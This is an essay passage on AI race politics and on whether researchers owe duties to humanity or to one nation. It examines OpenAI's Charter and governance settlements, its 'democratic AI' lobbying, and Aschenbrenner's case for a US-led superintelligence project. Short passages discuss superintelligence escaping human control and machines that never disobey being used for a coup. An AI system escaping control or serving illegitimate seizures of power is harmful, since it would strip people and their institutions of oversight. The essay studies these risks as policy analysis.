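OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The promise is not limited to projects in one country, so a laboratory in Shanghai could qualify as well as one in Seattle.

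OpenAI suggests that its promise to stop competing might typically take effect once a rival has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This condition is applied to each project separately, which could be a serious flaw. Suppose five careful rivals each have an independent 20% chance of building AGI in that period. OpenAI would keep competing because none of them reaches 50%. But the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The promise might therefore never take effect in a crowded race, where it is most needed. OpenAI also judges for itself whether a rival is careful enough.

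The Charter ends by committing OpenAI to cooperate with other research and policy institutions and to create "a global community working together to address AGI's global challenges." The company expected to publish less of its research as the dangers grew, but to share more of its work on safety and standards. Bohr wanted far more openness, though he would have recognised the goal of global cooperation.

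DeepMind and Anthropic have broader and vaguer aims. DeepMind, which started in London in 2010, set out to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, a slogan that names no beneficiaries. Google bought the company in 2014, and DeepMind now describes its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis also signed *Why we focus on AI*, a Google statement by Manyika, Dean and colleagues about improving the lives of "people everywhere". Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and wrote into its legal charter that its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Neither company has publicly promised to stop and help a rival.

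### Why a promise strengthens the objection

The cosmopolitan objection starts from general duties, which everyone has towards foreigners. A promise creates a special duty, the same kind that patriots say they owe their country. Someone who thinks special duties outrank general ones therefore can't dismiss a pledge to humanity as only a general duty. A researcher who joined OpenAI under its Charter has special duties both to her country and to humanity.

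A company's pledge to benefit all humanity also lets outsiders complain of a broken promise if the company favours one nation. A passer-by who ignores a drowning man neglects a duty that anyone would have had, but if the lifeguard on Goodin's beach leaves him to watch her own nephew paddle, she also breaks her word.

Still, a promise to humanity is strange because humanity cannot accept it or later release the company from it, as the recipient of a promise ordinarily can. Most people have never heard of the Charter. The company, not its engineers, also made the promise, and an engineer's contract is with the company.

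A professional oath may be a better comparison. A doctor has duties to patients she has never met, and her hospital's commitments bind her because she chose to work there. The comparison also helps OpenAI, because an army doctor can serve one side in a war without betraying her profession. The Geneva Conventions require her to treat the wounded in order of medical urgency, including enemy soldiers. Similarly, a researcher who has pledged to benefit everyone might work with her government, but she could not help build a system meant to subdue outsiders or do other work that treats them as expendable.

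(Patriots can point to promises as well. Immigrants who become American citizens ordinarily swear to do civilian work of national importance when the law requires it, and a good many AI researchers have taken that oath. No law so far requires anyone to build AGI.)

How much the pledge adds to an employee's objection depends on when she joined. Someone who turned down a better salary in 2018 because of the Charter took on its commitments and can reasonably feel betrayed if the company drops them. An employee who joined in 2026, after two years of public statements about beating China, has little reason to be surprised if it does.

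### Who can hold OpenAI to its mission

OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019, and in 2024 it planned to free that arm from the nonprofit's oversight. After pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it changed the plan in May 2025. Under the new plan, the business would become a public benefit corporation, whose legal charter names a public purpose besides profit, and the nonprofit would keep control of it. OpenAI (2025) defended the change, telling California's attorney general that it was part of nearly a decade of "continuous evolution in furtherance of its mission."

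In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to help. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies those people in OpenAI's case as "all of humanity". The attorney general, Kathy Jennings, therefore represents more than eight billion people, including foreigners, although only voters in Delaware, which has about a million residents, elected her.

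She obtained some real concessions. The nonprofit appoints and can remove the directors of the business. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not what shareholders stand to gain. A committee of the nonprofit can stop a model's release even if the company's own risk limits would allow it.

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* with OpenAI (2025) comes closer to giving the Charter's language legal force. In it, OpenAI accepted that the nonprofit's directors owe fiduciary duties to the "public beneficiaries", so the mission does bind them. But the attorney general, Rob Bonta, entered the agreement on behalf of the people of California, and much of the text concerns jobs, tax revenue and keeping the headquarters in the state. A San Francisco court hears any disputes. The terms apply only to the two parties, who can end the agreement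 by mutual consent without consulting people in other countries.

The strictest rule also covers only safety and security. On other questions, Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the public purpose against shareholders' returns. That balancing may well extend to the question cosmopolitans care about most, which is what governments the company sells to and on what terms.

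The other companies' pledges are even harder to enforce. Under Delaware law, directors of a public benefit corporation owe no legal duty to the people its purpose is supposed to benefit, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that purpose. Anthropic relies on a trust rather than a controlling charity. The trust's members have no financial interest in the company and can choose a majority of its board. Google is an ordinary company and can revise the principles on its website itself.

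Not For Private Gain's *November update*, written by campaigners against OpenAI's original plan, lists the Charter, including its promise to assist a rival, among the things that survived the settlement, but counts the nonprofit's governance once AGI is built among the losses. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because the nonprofit had never been seen to impose its values on the business. Its board did dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, citing a lack of candour, but he returned within a week and most of the directors who had removed him left.

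A lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, might have clarified how far the company's mission binds it. Musk claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman had taken the $38 million he gave to a charity and used it to build an $800 billion business. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide, on 18 May 2026, that he had sued too late, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They never considered whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal commentary, reports that the judge adopted their verdict two days later. Claims about competition were continuing alongside mediation, and Musk had not yet filed the appeal he says he wants.

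Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning humanity for its investors, so even a victory for him would have left open the cosmopolitan's question of whether the company may favour one country. Nobody has asked a court to decide that. On the day Delaware announced its settlement, Delaware senator Chris Coons welcomed it in his office's *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025) for leaving control with "a non-profit focusing on Americans' best interests", although OpenAI had not promised to focus on Americans.

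### The turn towards "democratic AI"

OpenAI's founders at first talked as though countries hardly mattered. QOSHE's *Whose National Security?* (2025), a repost of an article in The Intercept, recalls a 2015 interview in which Altman imagined AI "freely owned by the world". Asked about sharing the technology abroad, he wondered how anyone could choose between Google, the US government, the Chinese government and ISIS if only one of them could have it. (The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it isn't a neutral observer.)

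By July 2024 Altman had sided with the United States and its allies. In a Washington Post article (quoted at length in Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'*), he asked whether the future would belong to a global AI that they spread for everyone's benefit or to one that authoritarian regimes use to entrench their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. He added that whichever countries and engineers are ahead have a duty to choose the democratic path now. Altman asks engineers to help their country win because of what would happen to everyone if it lost, whereas Karp and Zamiska ask them to serve it to repay a debt.

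The case for racing depends heavily on there being no third option, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a democratic lead is worth 70 to humanity, an authoritarian lead 20, and control shared between the two sides 90. If racing gives the democracies an 80% chance of leading, its expected value is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60. Suppose negotiating for shared control succeeds with probability x, and that if it fails, the delay has cut the chance of a democratic lead to 60%, which lowers the expected value to 50. Negotiating is then better if 90x + 50(1 − x) > 60, so x must be above 25%. Altman's sentence amounts to a claim that x is close to zero. That may be right, but it is a forecast about diplomacy, and running an AI company gives no special insight into that.

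In February 2025 Google dropped two pledges from the AI principles it had adopted in 2018 after protests by its employees. The pledges had ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates international norms. In Google's *Responsible AI*, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, pointed to global competition in a complicated geopolitical landscape and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". Cosmopolitanism does not rule out making weapons, so the end of the weapons pledge matters less to a cosmopolitan than the reason Google gave. Ten days later Axios (2025) published an interview in which Hassabis warned that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe, and that rules work only if most nations agree to them. He evidently wants democracies to lead without a race, and it is hard to see how he could have both.

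OpenAI's advice to the White House on 13 March 2025 was much blunter. Lehane (2025), its head of global affairs, opened by citing a presidential order on sustaining America's "global dominance" and urged the government to ensure that American-led AI prevails over AI led by the Chinese Communist Party. He proposed sorting countries into three tiers. Those that commit to democratic AI principles would get the freest access, those that had let restricted chips leak would face tighter security, and China and a few countries aligned with it would get no democratic AI systems. He also asked the government to fund custom models, trained on classified data, for tasks such as geospatial intelligence and classified nuclear work.

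Lehane's tiers are hard to reconcile with the Charter. If the careful laboratory in Shanghai came close to AGI, OpenAI would have promised to help it while asking the US government to deny it access to American systems. Lehane does list preventing governments from using AI "to threaten or coerce other states" as a principle of democratic AI. A cosmopolitan would gladly accept that principle, but Lehane did not say how it would apply to a government seeking global dominance.

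OpenAI for Countries followed on 7 May. It offers foreign governments help with data centres and a customised ChatGPT. In return, they invest in American infrastructure and so, as OpenAI (2025) put it, in "continued US-led AI leadership". According to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025), OpenAI would work closely with the US government to decide where its technology could go.

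The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies that allows no political parties. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI nonetheless described the programme as "rooted in democratic values". It also said that a cluster in Abu Dhabi could serve an area with up to half the world's population. The Emirates are not democratic in the sense that their people govern themselves. The choice of partner makes sense if "democratic" means aligned with Washington, but then the word no longer gives outsiders a reason to welcome the project.

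### Whether OpenAI found the means or replaced the aim

OpenAI answers the charge of nationalism by arguing that serving the United States serves everyone. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told The Intercept that working closely with the US government is "critical to advancing our mission", because America is uniquely placed to shape global norms for safe and widely beneficial AI. OpenAI made the same argument in a paper on security, while conceding that its "mission is global".

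On this account, the company has kept its aim and learned how to achieve it. A more suspicious reading is that it has changed its aim and kept the slogan. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, a legal essay about OpenAI's turn to profit, imagines a friend, Ben, who has lectured everyone for years about how eating meat endangers humanity. When Ben orders a steak one Friday and explains that saving humanity may not require being vegan after all, he might have learned something or might just have wanted a steak.

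The wording of OpenAI's documents gives mixed evidence:

| Date | Audience | Whom the work is for |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | The public | "humanity as a whole" |
| March 2025 | The White House | "a brighter future for all Americans", and AI that "benefits everyone" |
| May 2025 | California's attorney general | "all of humanity" |
| April 2026 | The public | "all of humanity" |

Whom OpenAI says it will benefit depends more on the audience than on the date. On 27 October 2025, the date of its agreement with California about its duty to the public, OpenAI (2025) also wrote to the White House about what "maintaining the country's lead in AI" would take. In *OpenAI #11*, the blogger Zvi accused the company of "full jingoism" over its March submission. But lobbyists tend to tell officials what they want to hear, so that submission alone can't show what OpenAI is trying to achieve.

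OpenAI's mission statement has also lost some of its qualifications. Willison, a programmer who collected the versions in OpenAI's tax filings, found that the 2016 version promised to benefit humanity unconstrained by the need to make money. That language was later dropped, and Gioino (2026) reported that OpenAI also removed the language about safety when it restructured. Each time, OpenAI kept humanity as the beneficiary and removed conditions that might have constrained the company.

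A better test is whether OpenAI can say when it would stop pursuing a national lead. If that lead is a way of benefiting humanity, pursuing it must stop helping in some circumstances, for example if the government used AI to coerce its neighbours, or if racing itself became the main danger. The Charter includes such a condition in its promise to stop competing and start assisting another project, but Lehane's submission does not.

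In April 2026, Altman (2026) repeated OpenAI's mission in *Our principles*, but the five principles he listed include neither the fiduciary duty nor the promise to assist a rival. He did expect periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, a weaker statement that also supports cooperation. He promised to be open about when and why the company's operating principles change, but did not explain why the two commitments were left out. The settlements with the two states still tie the company to the Charter, so the promise to assist a rival formally stands.

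On balance, the evidence fits a company that sincerely adopted national leadership as a means of benefiting all humanity and gradually stopped asking whether it still works. That is less damning than having replaced the original aim. For a researcher deciding whether to stay, the difference may be small, because in both cases nobody at the company is checking whether national leadership still benefits humanity.

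### The three lenses of late 2026

In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from late 2026, OpenAI views AI development through "three overlapping lenses: commercial, national, and human." It argues that competition between companies drives progress and keeps power dispersed, that countries need capable systems for their security, and that everyone shares an interest in the responsible development of superintelligence. The company therefore wants developers to keep competing commercially and nationally while agreeing on common safety standards.

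It proposes evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and a rule that nobody passes a capability threshold without showing that the safeguards are good enough. It suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model scores lower. OpenAI published its own progress on this measure although rivals could learn from it, much as Bohr wanted the side in the lead to offer information first. Perplexity scores are comparable only if every laboratory uses the same text and divides it into words in the same way.

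The statement ranks the human lens first in one case. OpenAI says it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its own future. This is a condition for stopping development, and it is stronger than anything in the Charter. A company that meant this would refuse a general who wanted the next model before its safeguards were ready.

No such ranking exists for the conflict that troubles cosmopolitans. If a superintelligence worked perfectly and obeyed one government, humans would still control the future, but most people would have no share in that control. OpenAI rejects a race that leaves one company as the sole winner, but says nothing comparable about one nation. It calls the question of how far superintelligence should exceed us "one that society must answer", without saying whether it means American society or the world's. National security and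 the interests of everyone else are described as overlapping, which does not tell a researcher what to do when national security requires dominance that everyone else has reason to fear.

OpenAI does not commit to stopping alone either. It complains that it has to make consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow similar standards, and mentions that its own pause in September set it back against competitors. The complaint is fair, but the shared standards it wants would require Chinese laboratories to take part. Eighteen months earlier, OpenAI had advised the White House to beat those laboratories.

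### A promise is not a mandate

Foreigners can't vote in US elections, and they have no vote in a private laboratory either. A laboratory's pledge to benefit them doesn't give them a vote, nor does it give the laboratory the right to make decisions for them. The US government at least has a mandate from American voters, which OpenAI's board lacks.

OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* rejects the idea that one firm or oligopoly should control "the basic architecture of human society", and Altman wants democratic processes to settle the key decisions about AI. The company's *Built for broad benefit* also opposes concentrating power among a few governments. But OpenAI decided on its own to build AGI, and it still has much of the say over how fast to proceed.

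Using a chatbot to draft an email hardly supplies the missing consent to superintelligence, even though users are free to leave. OpenAI claimed more than 400 million users in March 2025, most of them probably outside the United States. That was about 5% of the world's population, slightly more than the share who are American, but the other 95% face the same risks.

The criticism succeeds against any company that treats its pledge as permission. It doesn't release the company from the pledge, because people can owe a duty to someone who never authorised them to act, as drivers do to pedestrians. It also doesn't show that the company should hand its decisions to the US government, which has no mandate from Indonesians either.

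## Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for a project led by democracies

OpenAI's defence, that serving the United States serves everyone, needs a supporting argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee, published the fullest one in June 2024 in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He expects AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence by 2030, and he wants a coalition of democracies to reach both first. In a later chapter, *The Project*, he imagines a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site to develop the technology under the US government. He tells them that it will be their duty "to serve the free world—and all of humanity."

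Aschenbrenner's democracies-first reply to the cosmopolitan is that, for now, nobody can help the second of his two beneficiaries without helping the first, which is why he names both.

### From military advantage to a duty

Set out in steps, Aschenbrenner's argument runs:

1. Whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage.
2. China can compete, by building power plants faster than America and stealing its algorithms.
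3. A dictator with superintelligence could make his rule permanent and impose it abroad.
4. No treaty would hold, because a country that secretly broke it could win everything.
5. Making superintelligence safe takes time, which only a country well ahead can spare.
6. The United States and its allies must therefore win, preferably by years.

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to argue that a lead in AI could be decisive in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to pack a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's was. He thinks such a lead would defeat even nuclear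 deterrence, because better sensors could find submarines and tiny drones could sabotage missiles before anyone launched them.

The third step in Aschenbrenner's argument is that AI could lock in a dictator's power. Past dictators depended on soldiers and policemen who might refuse to shoot. A ruler with obedient robots would not need them, and could also use AI to check each citizen for signs of disloyalty.

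Aschenbrenner compares a treaty on AI to complete nuclear disarmament, under which the first superpower to cheat could have dominated the other. He thinks a few months of secret work on AI could be just as decisive. Cheating mattered less under the arms cuts of the 1980s because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have gained it very little.

To illustrate the fifth step, suppose a laboratory finds warning signs in its newest system and needs six months to deal with them. If its country is two years ahead, it will still be 18 months ahead after the delay. If its country is only two months ahead, it will fall four months behind, so its leaders will be strongly tempted to ignore the signs. Once America is clearly going to win, Aschenbrenner would offer China a share of superintelligence's peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in exchange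 for accepting limits on the technology.

Aschenbrenner bases the duty on the expected results for everyone, not on what engineers owe Silicon Valley's benefactors. It would therefore bind a researcher in Seoul as much as one in San Francisco, and on this view an engineer in Hangzhou ought to refuse to help her own government. Like Sidgwick's special duties, it lapses once serving the democracies stops being the best way to serve everyone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds a version of this view. A cosmopolitan can accept all of this reasoning, so she has to dispute the forecast of those results.

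### How far he is a nationalist

Aschenbrenner says that he supports freedom and democracy "because I don't know what the right values are", which distinguishes him from an ordinary nationalist even though he writes that "the United States must win". He trusts societies that can experiment, argue and correct their mistakes. In 1968, Sakharov gave much the same reason for wanting intellectual freedom. An Indonesian could share this reason, because it doesn't assume that Americans know best how she should live. She could also hold Aschenbrenner to it. If a victorious America used its lead to stop other countries from going their own way, it would be acting against the reason he gave for wanting it to win.

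Aschenbrenner also proposes a close American pact with democratic allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, and an offer to share the technology's peaceful benefits with other countries, including dictatorships.

Aschenbrenner describes his main claim about a government project as "not normative, but descriptive". He thinks officials will take charge once they understand what is coming, whatever anyone in San Francisco would prefer, and that the leading laboratories will merge more or less voluntarily by 2027 or 2028. A forecast that something will happen gives nobody a reason to help it along, and an inevitable project will go ahead without any particular researcher. To get from the forecast to a duty to help, he needs to say that good people would make the project better. He comes close to this when he says that its timing, its allies and its competence are still open. But he also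 makes normative claims when he calls the project the only sane option and says that AI laboratories have a duty to work with the military.

### From the Commission's proposal to the Genesis Mission

Five months after Aschenbrenner published his essays, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman judged in *The Manhattan Trap* that the idea of such a program was gaining influence but had not yet done much to change military or industrial policy. Most politicians wanted a general technological lead over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence.

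The nearest thing to such a programme so far is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. According to *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a US government website, the mission joins 15 federal agencies with companies, universities and the Department of Energy's laboratories to apply AI to scientific problems. The order aims to further America's "technological dominance and global strategic leadership", as quoted in CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission*. Japan became the first foreign partner and was to pay half of a $1 billion budget.

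The Genesis Mission, which people have compared with the Manhattan Project, mostly uses AI to speed up research on things like fusion, chips and medicines. It does not put the leading AI laboratories under government direction. Its reported budget is about a thousandth of what Aschenbrenner thought a single computing cluster for superintelligence would cost. Under another order Trump signed in 2026, companies would voluntarily let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before release, but officials would not control the companies.

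The United States has announced the race Aschenbrenner describes but has not set up the project he proposes. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). On its website, the government now says that America is in a race for "Super Intelligence" and intends to win. The new name is not evidence about the technology, since the government also uses it when promising "SI literacy" for schoolchildren. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a national AGI project by 2027 or 2028 could still come true.

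Gibbons (2026) warns in the subtitle of *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are "Steering AI Policy Off Course". One obvious difference is that the Manhattan Project had no customers, while an AI laboratory that moved to the desert would leave behind a business with hundreds of millions of users, whom its rivals would want.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept much of the outlook of those who favor racing but question whether the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15, but it might not defeat one at level 29. If progress is fairly steady, the leader never gets far enough ahead to dominate.

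Rivals can also catch up by theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put most AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level scale of cybersecurity, where only level five withstands a determined attack by a powerful state. Aschenbrenner agrees that security is terrible and regards this as the best reason for a government project. But the Manhattan Project had armed guards, censored mail and a general in charge, and Hall and Fuchs still passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

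James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues discuss, doubts that even superintelligence could reliably disarm a nuclear power, because the weaker side can take countermeasures. If a country with a few surviving submarines can still destroy its attacker's cities, nobody can dictate terms to it, and losing the race would be bad but not final.

Aschenbrenner answers that progress will not be steady. If AI takes over AI research, a few months could separate systems about as good as humans from systems far better. Katzke and Futerman use this answer against him. They argue that there is little to win by racing if progress is slow. The faster AI improves itself, the more decisive a lead becomes, but the less time anyone has to work out how to control the resulting systems, so the winner may lose control of them.

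That objection is strong against a close race but weaker against a country two years ahead, which could slow its own progress at the dangerous point. This is why Aschenbrenner wants a long lead. But such a country has to be willing to stop. Much of today's safety research consists of tests that show whether a system has become dangerous, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a warning is useless to people who won't act on it. Racing also gives researchers less time at each stage. If a race doubles the speed of development, they have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

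Supporters of racing to AGI reply that the best safety research needs the newest models, first to study and later to use as automated researchers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that this argument has some force for technical problems. It is much weaker for political ones, because a faster model won't by itself be enough to persuade Beijing not to strike a data centre or to get a law through Congress.

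Rendall and colleagues also doubt that Washington would spend its lead on safety. They note that the Trump administration has sought "global AI dominance" while showing little interest in whether superintelligence would do what people want. Its cost-cutting drive in early 2025 also led to the dismissal of most federal staff working on AI. The voluntary reviews of 2026 show somewhat more concern. But Aschenbrenner's argument depends on a government giving up six months of a two-year lead because its scientists are worried. Neither the Americans in 1945 nor the Soviet leaders who ignored Sakharov made that kind of concession to their scientists.

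### The danger of war before anyone wins

Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would let one country disarm all the others, the others would have good reason to attack before the project was finished. A limited strike on data centres or chip factories would be very risky, but a government might prefer it to living permanently at a rival's mercy.

They think the United States could avoid this danger in only three situations, none of which helps the case for racing. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would not need to hurry. The United States might try to hide its progress, but the project's enormous use of power and hardware, and the movements of its researchers, would give it away. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be close, and the United States would not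 have the long lead that was supposed to give it time for safety.

Espionage makes things no easier. If China can steal the models, America's lead disappears. If it can't, China has more reason to attack.

This argument assumes that governments think clearly about a technology that does not yet exist. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, suspect that many leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a nuclear power starting a war over something that looks harmless. History gives them some support, since the United States did not attack Stalin's atomic programme even while it had the only bombs. But it did risk nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and leaders might do the same once they could see a rival's systems improving by the week. Taiwan adds to the danger, because so many of the world's advanced chips come from an island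 that China claims.

Aschenbrenner acknowledges that the incentives for a first strike will at first be tremendous, and he wants to offer China non-interference partly to prevent one. But China would have to believe the offer. By his own account, a country with superintelligence could obliterate a rival's forces without taking significant casualties, so Beijing would have little reason to trust a promise that nobody could make Washington keep. Bohr wanted the talks to come first for this reason, but Aschenbrenner puts them last.

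### Treaties, and whether China is racing

The case for a race also assumes that someone else is racing. Rendall and colleagues say that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as though it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". American policy has also been inconsistent, since Washington has let Nvidia sell China some of its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions.

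Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no true race had begun. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies gave away many of their best models. The American government's rhetoric has changed since then, and the lack of public evidence cannot rule out a secret Chinese effort. Aschenbrenner expected China to start racing once it saw what AI could do, but never claimed that it already was. The critics worry that American declarations will lead China to race, because a Chinese official who reads that the United States intends to win may reasonably conclude that China should compete.

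Katzke and Futerman think the two countries are in what they call a trust dilemma, the second situation described earlier, in which each would hold back if it trusted the other to do so. In their illustration, a country that holds back scores 10 if its rival does the same and 0 if its rival races, while a country that races scores 2 if its rival holds back and 1 if its rival races too. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is better when 10p > 2p + (1 − p), so p only has to exceed about 11%. The numbers are invented, but they show that the more dangerous a race is for everyone, the less trust an agreement needs.

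The other pair of critics, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, arrive at payoffs that help Aschenbrenner more than they seem to notice. After allowing for the dangers of a race and the doubtful value of winning, they give a country 3 whether it races or holds back, provided its rival holds back. If the rival races, the country gets 1 for racing and 0 for holding back. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Racing no longer does better in every case, but it never does worse, so a nervous government would still choose it. Their argument therefore depends on their further claims that a country's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race and that cooperation brings additional benefits. They take no position on what to do about a rival who is certain to race, which is the situation Aschenbrenner fears most.

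His point about breakout also remains serious. Katzke and Futerman hope that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project apart from civilian AI, but data centres for the two can look much alike. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make it possible to build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so even a well-inspected agreement might last only for a while. A treaty that held for ten years would still be very valuable, since Aschenbrenner himself thinks two years could be decisive for safety, though he wants only one side to have that time.

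Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed another way to deal with cheats. Each power would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, so that no one would benefit from breaking out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that this might gain time, but they worry that if cyberattacks stopped working and missiles were the only threat left, a government might bomb a data centre in the mistaken belief that a rival was training something inside. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) consider whether countries might instead agree to a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest.

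### Threats to the nation and threats to humanity

In a 2023 doctoral thesis, the political scientist Nathan Sears examined how great powers had responded to dangers to everyone, from atomic energy in the 1940s to climate change. He found that they usually failed when leaders came to see the danger as a threat to their own nation rather than to humanity. A government that fears for its nation wants secrecy, speed and superior force, and treats restraint as weakness, while one that fears for humanity wants inspections and shared limits, which need the trust that secrecy destroys. The talks over the Baruch Plan fit this pattern well, since each side tried to stop the other from gaining an advantage.

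Aschenbrenner calls AGI "an existential challenge for the national security of the United States". On Sears's account, persuading officials of this would make it harder for Aschenbrenner to get the slow, careful project he wants, because the people who took charge would have learned to see delay as the danger. Aschenbrenner hopes that they would race until they were well ahead and then become cautious, but Rotblat saw that little changed at Los Alamos when the German threat disappeared.

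The history may be weaker evidence than Sears thought. Perhaps governments talk about national survival when they are already bitter rivals, and the rivalry causes both the talk and the failure to cooperate. Countries cooperated to protect the ozone layer, but the refrigerant gases they gave up would not have helped any of them win a war.

Katzke and Futerman disagree with Sears on one point. He thought it strange that states concerned with their survival neglect threats to the whole species, since no nation can outlive humanity. They answer that a state may knowingly accept a danger to humanity to avoid a likelier danger to itself. In their example, America thinks there is a 10% chance that its superintelligence will escape control and threaten human survival. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, leading either to the same disaster or to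 Chinese dominance. A government that considers Chinese dominance as bad as that disaster will go ahead, since that is the smaller risk.

A cosmopolitan will ask whether extinction and lasting rule by a rival are equally bad. When Arthur Compton, a physicist in the Manhattan Project, discussed the possibility that the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, he said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than risk ending mankind. Let the harm of extinction be 1 and that of lasting rule by a rival be k, and suppose that a Chinese system would also have a 10% chance of escaping control. Going ahead then has an expected harm of 0.1. Holding back has an expected harm of 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9k), which is larger only if k is above about 0.44. America should therefore build if a permanent dictatorship would be half as bad as extinction, but not if it would be a third as bad.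 If carelessness raised the Chinese project's chance of disaster to 50%, America should go ahead for any positive k.

Compton's answer may be less humane than it sounds. Aschenbrenner fears a permanent dictatorship that people born under it could never overthrow. A cosmopolitan who takes future generations seriously may well set k quite high.

### Whether the winner would stay democratic

Katzke and Futerman agree that a world led by the United States would be better than one led by China or Russia, provided that America remains liberal and democratic. They then argue that success would put American liberal democracy at risk. A system that gave the United States a decisive advantage over other countries would also give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over other Americans. The project would also have built it quickly and in secret, without public debate. Rendall and colleagues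 likewise warn of "*internal* dictators".

Aschenbrenner says that America's courts, Congress and constitution have restrained its government for centuries, although the army has always been strong enough to seize power. He would have the Senate confirm the project's leaders, and he does not want to repeat the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which was hidden even from the vice-president. He argues that if private companies build superintelligence instead, a chief executive might be able to overthrow the government. He writes that companies' special governance arrangements "collapsed the first time they were tested". OpenAI's board had lasted less than a week in its fight with Altman.

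Aschenbrenner is right that leaving AGI to companies would not remove the danger. But he relies partly on generals refusing to obey illegal orders, and his own account of dictatorship explains why superintelligence would weaken that check. Robots that never disobey would be as useful to an American president who wanted to stay in office as to a Chinese one. A constitution restrains a government because thousands of people have to carry out the government's orders and some of them will refuse. Once machines carry out those orders, the machines have to be able to refuse, and somebody has to decide which orders they should refuse. Katzke and Futerman think this is a problem for political philosophy as well as engineering, and that a race would leave no time to work on it.

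Elections are therefore not enough to support the reply. A country can hold fair elections while its courts and legislature lose their power over the executive, and the winner of the next election would then inherit superintelligence with little to restrain them. Aschenbrenner says that the government is needed "regardless of the Administration". Few Americans of either party would say this so calmly if they pictured the president they trust least. In September 2026, according to a New York Times headline that Rendall and colleagues cite, Trump said that a smart president was all it took to rein in AI. Someone who believes that sees no need for most of the checks that Aschenbrenner's argument depends on.

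The country also has to stay democratic for as long as its advantage lasts. If an established democracy had only a 1% chance of breaking down each year, the chance of at least one breakdown over 50 years would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Many countries with ordinary weapons have recovered from such breakdowns, but a leader who abolished elections while controlling superintelligence might be able to prevent them from ever being restored. This risk would be much smaller if America used a short lead to set up lasting limits on everyone, including itself, than if it kept permanent superiority.

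A researcher who accepts Aschenbrenner's argument thus has reason to attach conditions to her service, since joining a project without adequate safeguards would not serve the free world. Before joining, she could ask whether Congress can inspect the project, whether judges have any authority over it, and whether the models will refuse to help with a coup.

### What people outside the alliance would get

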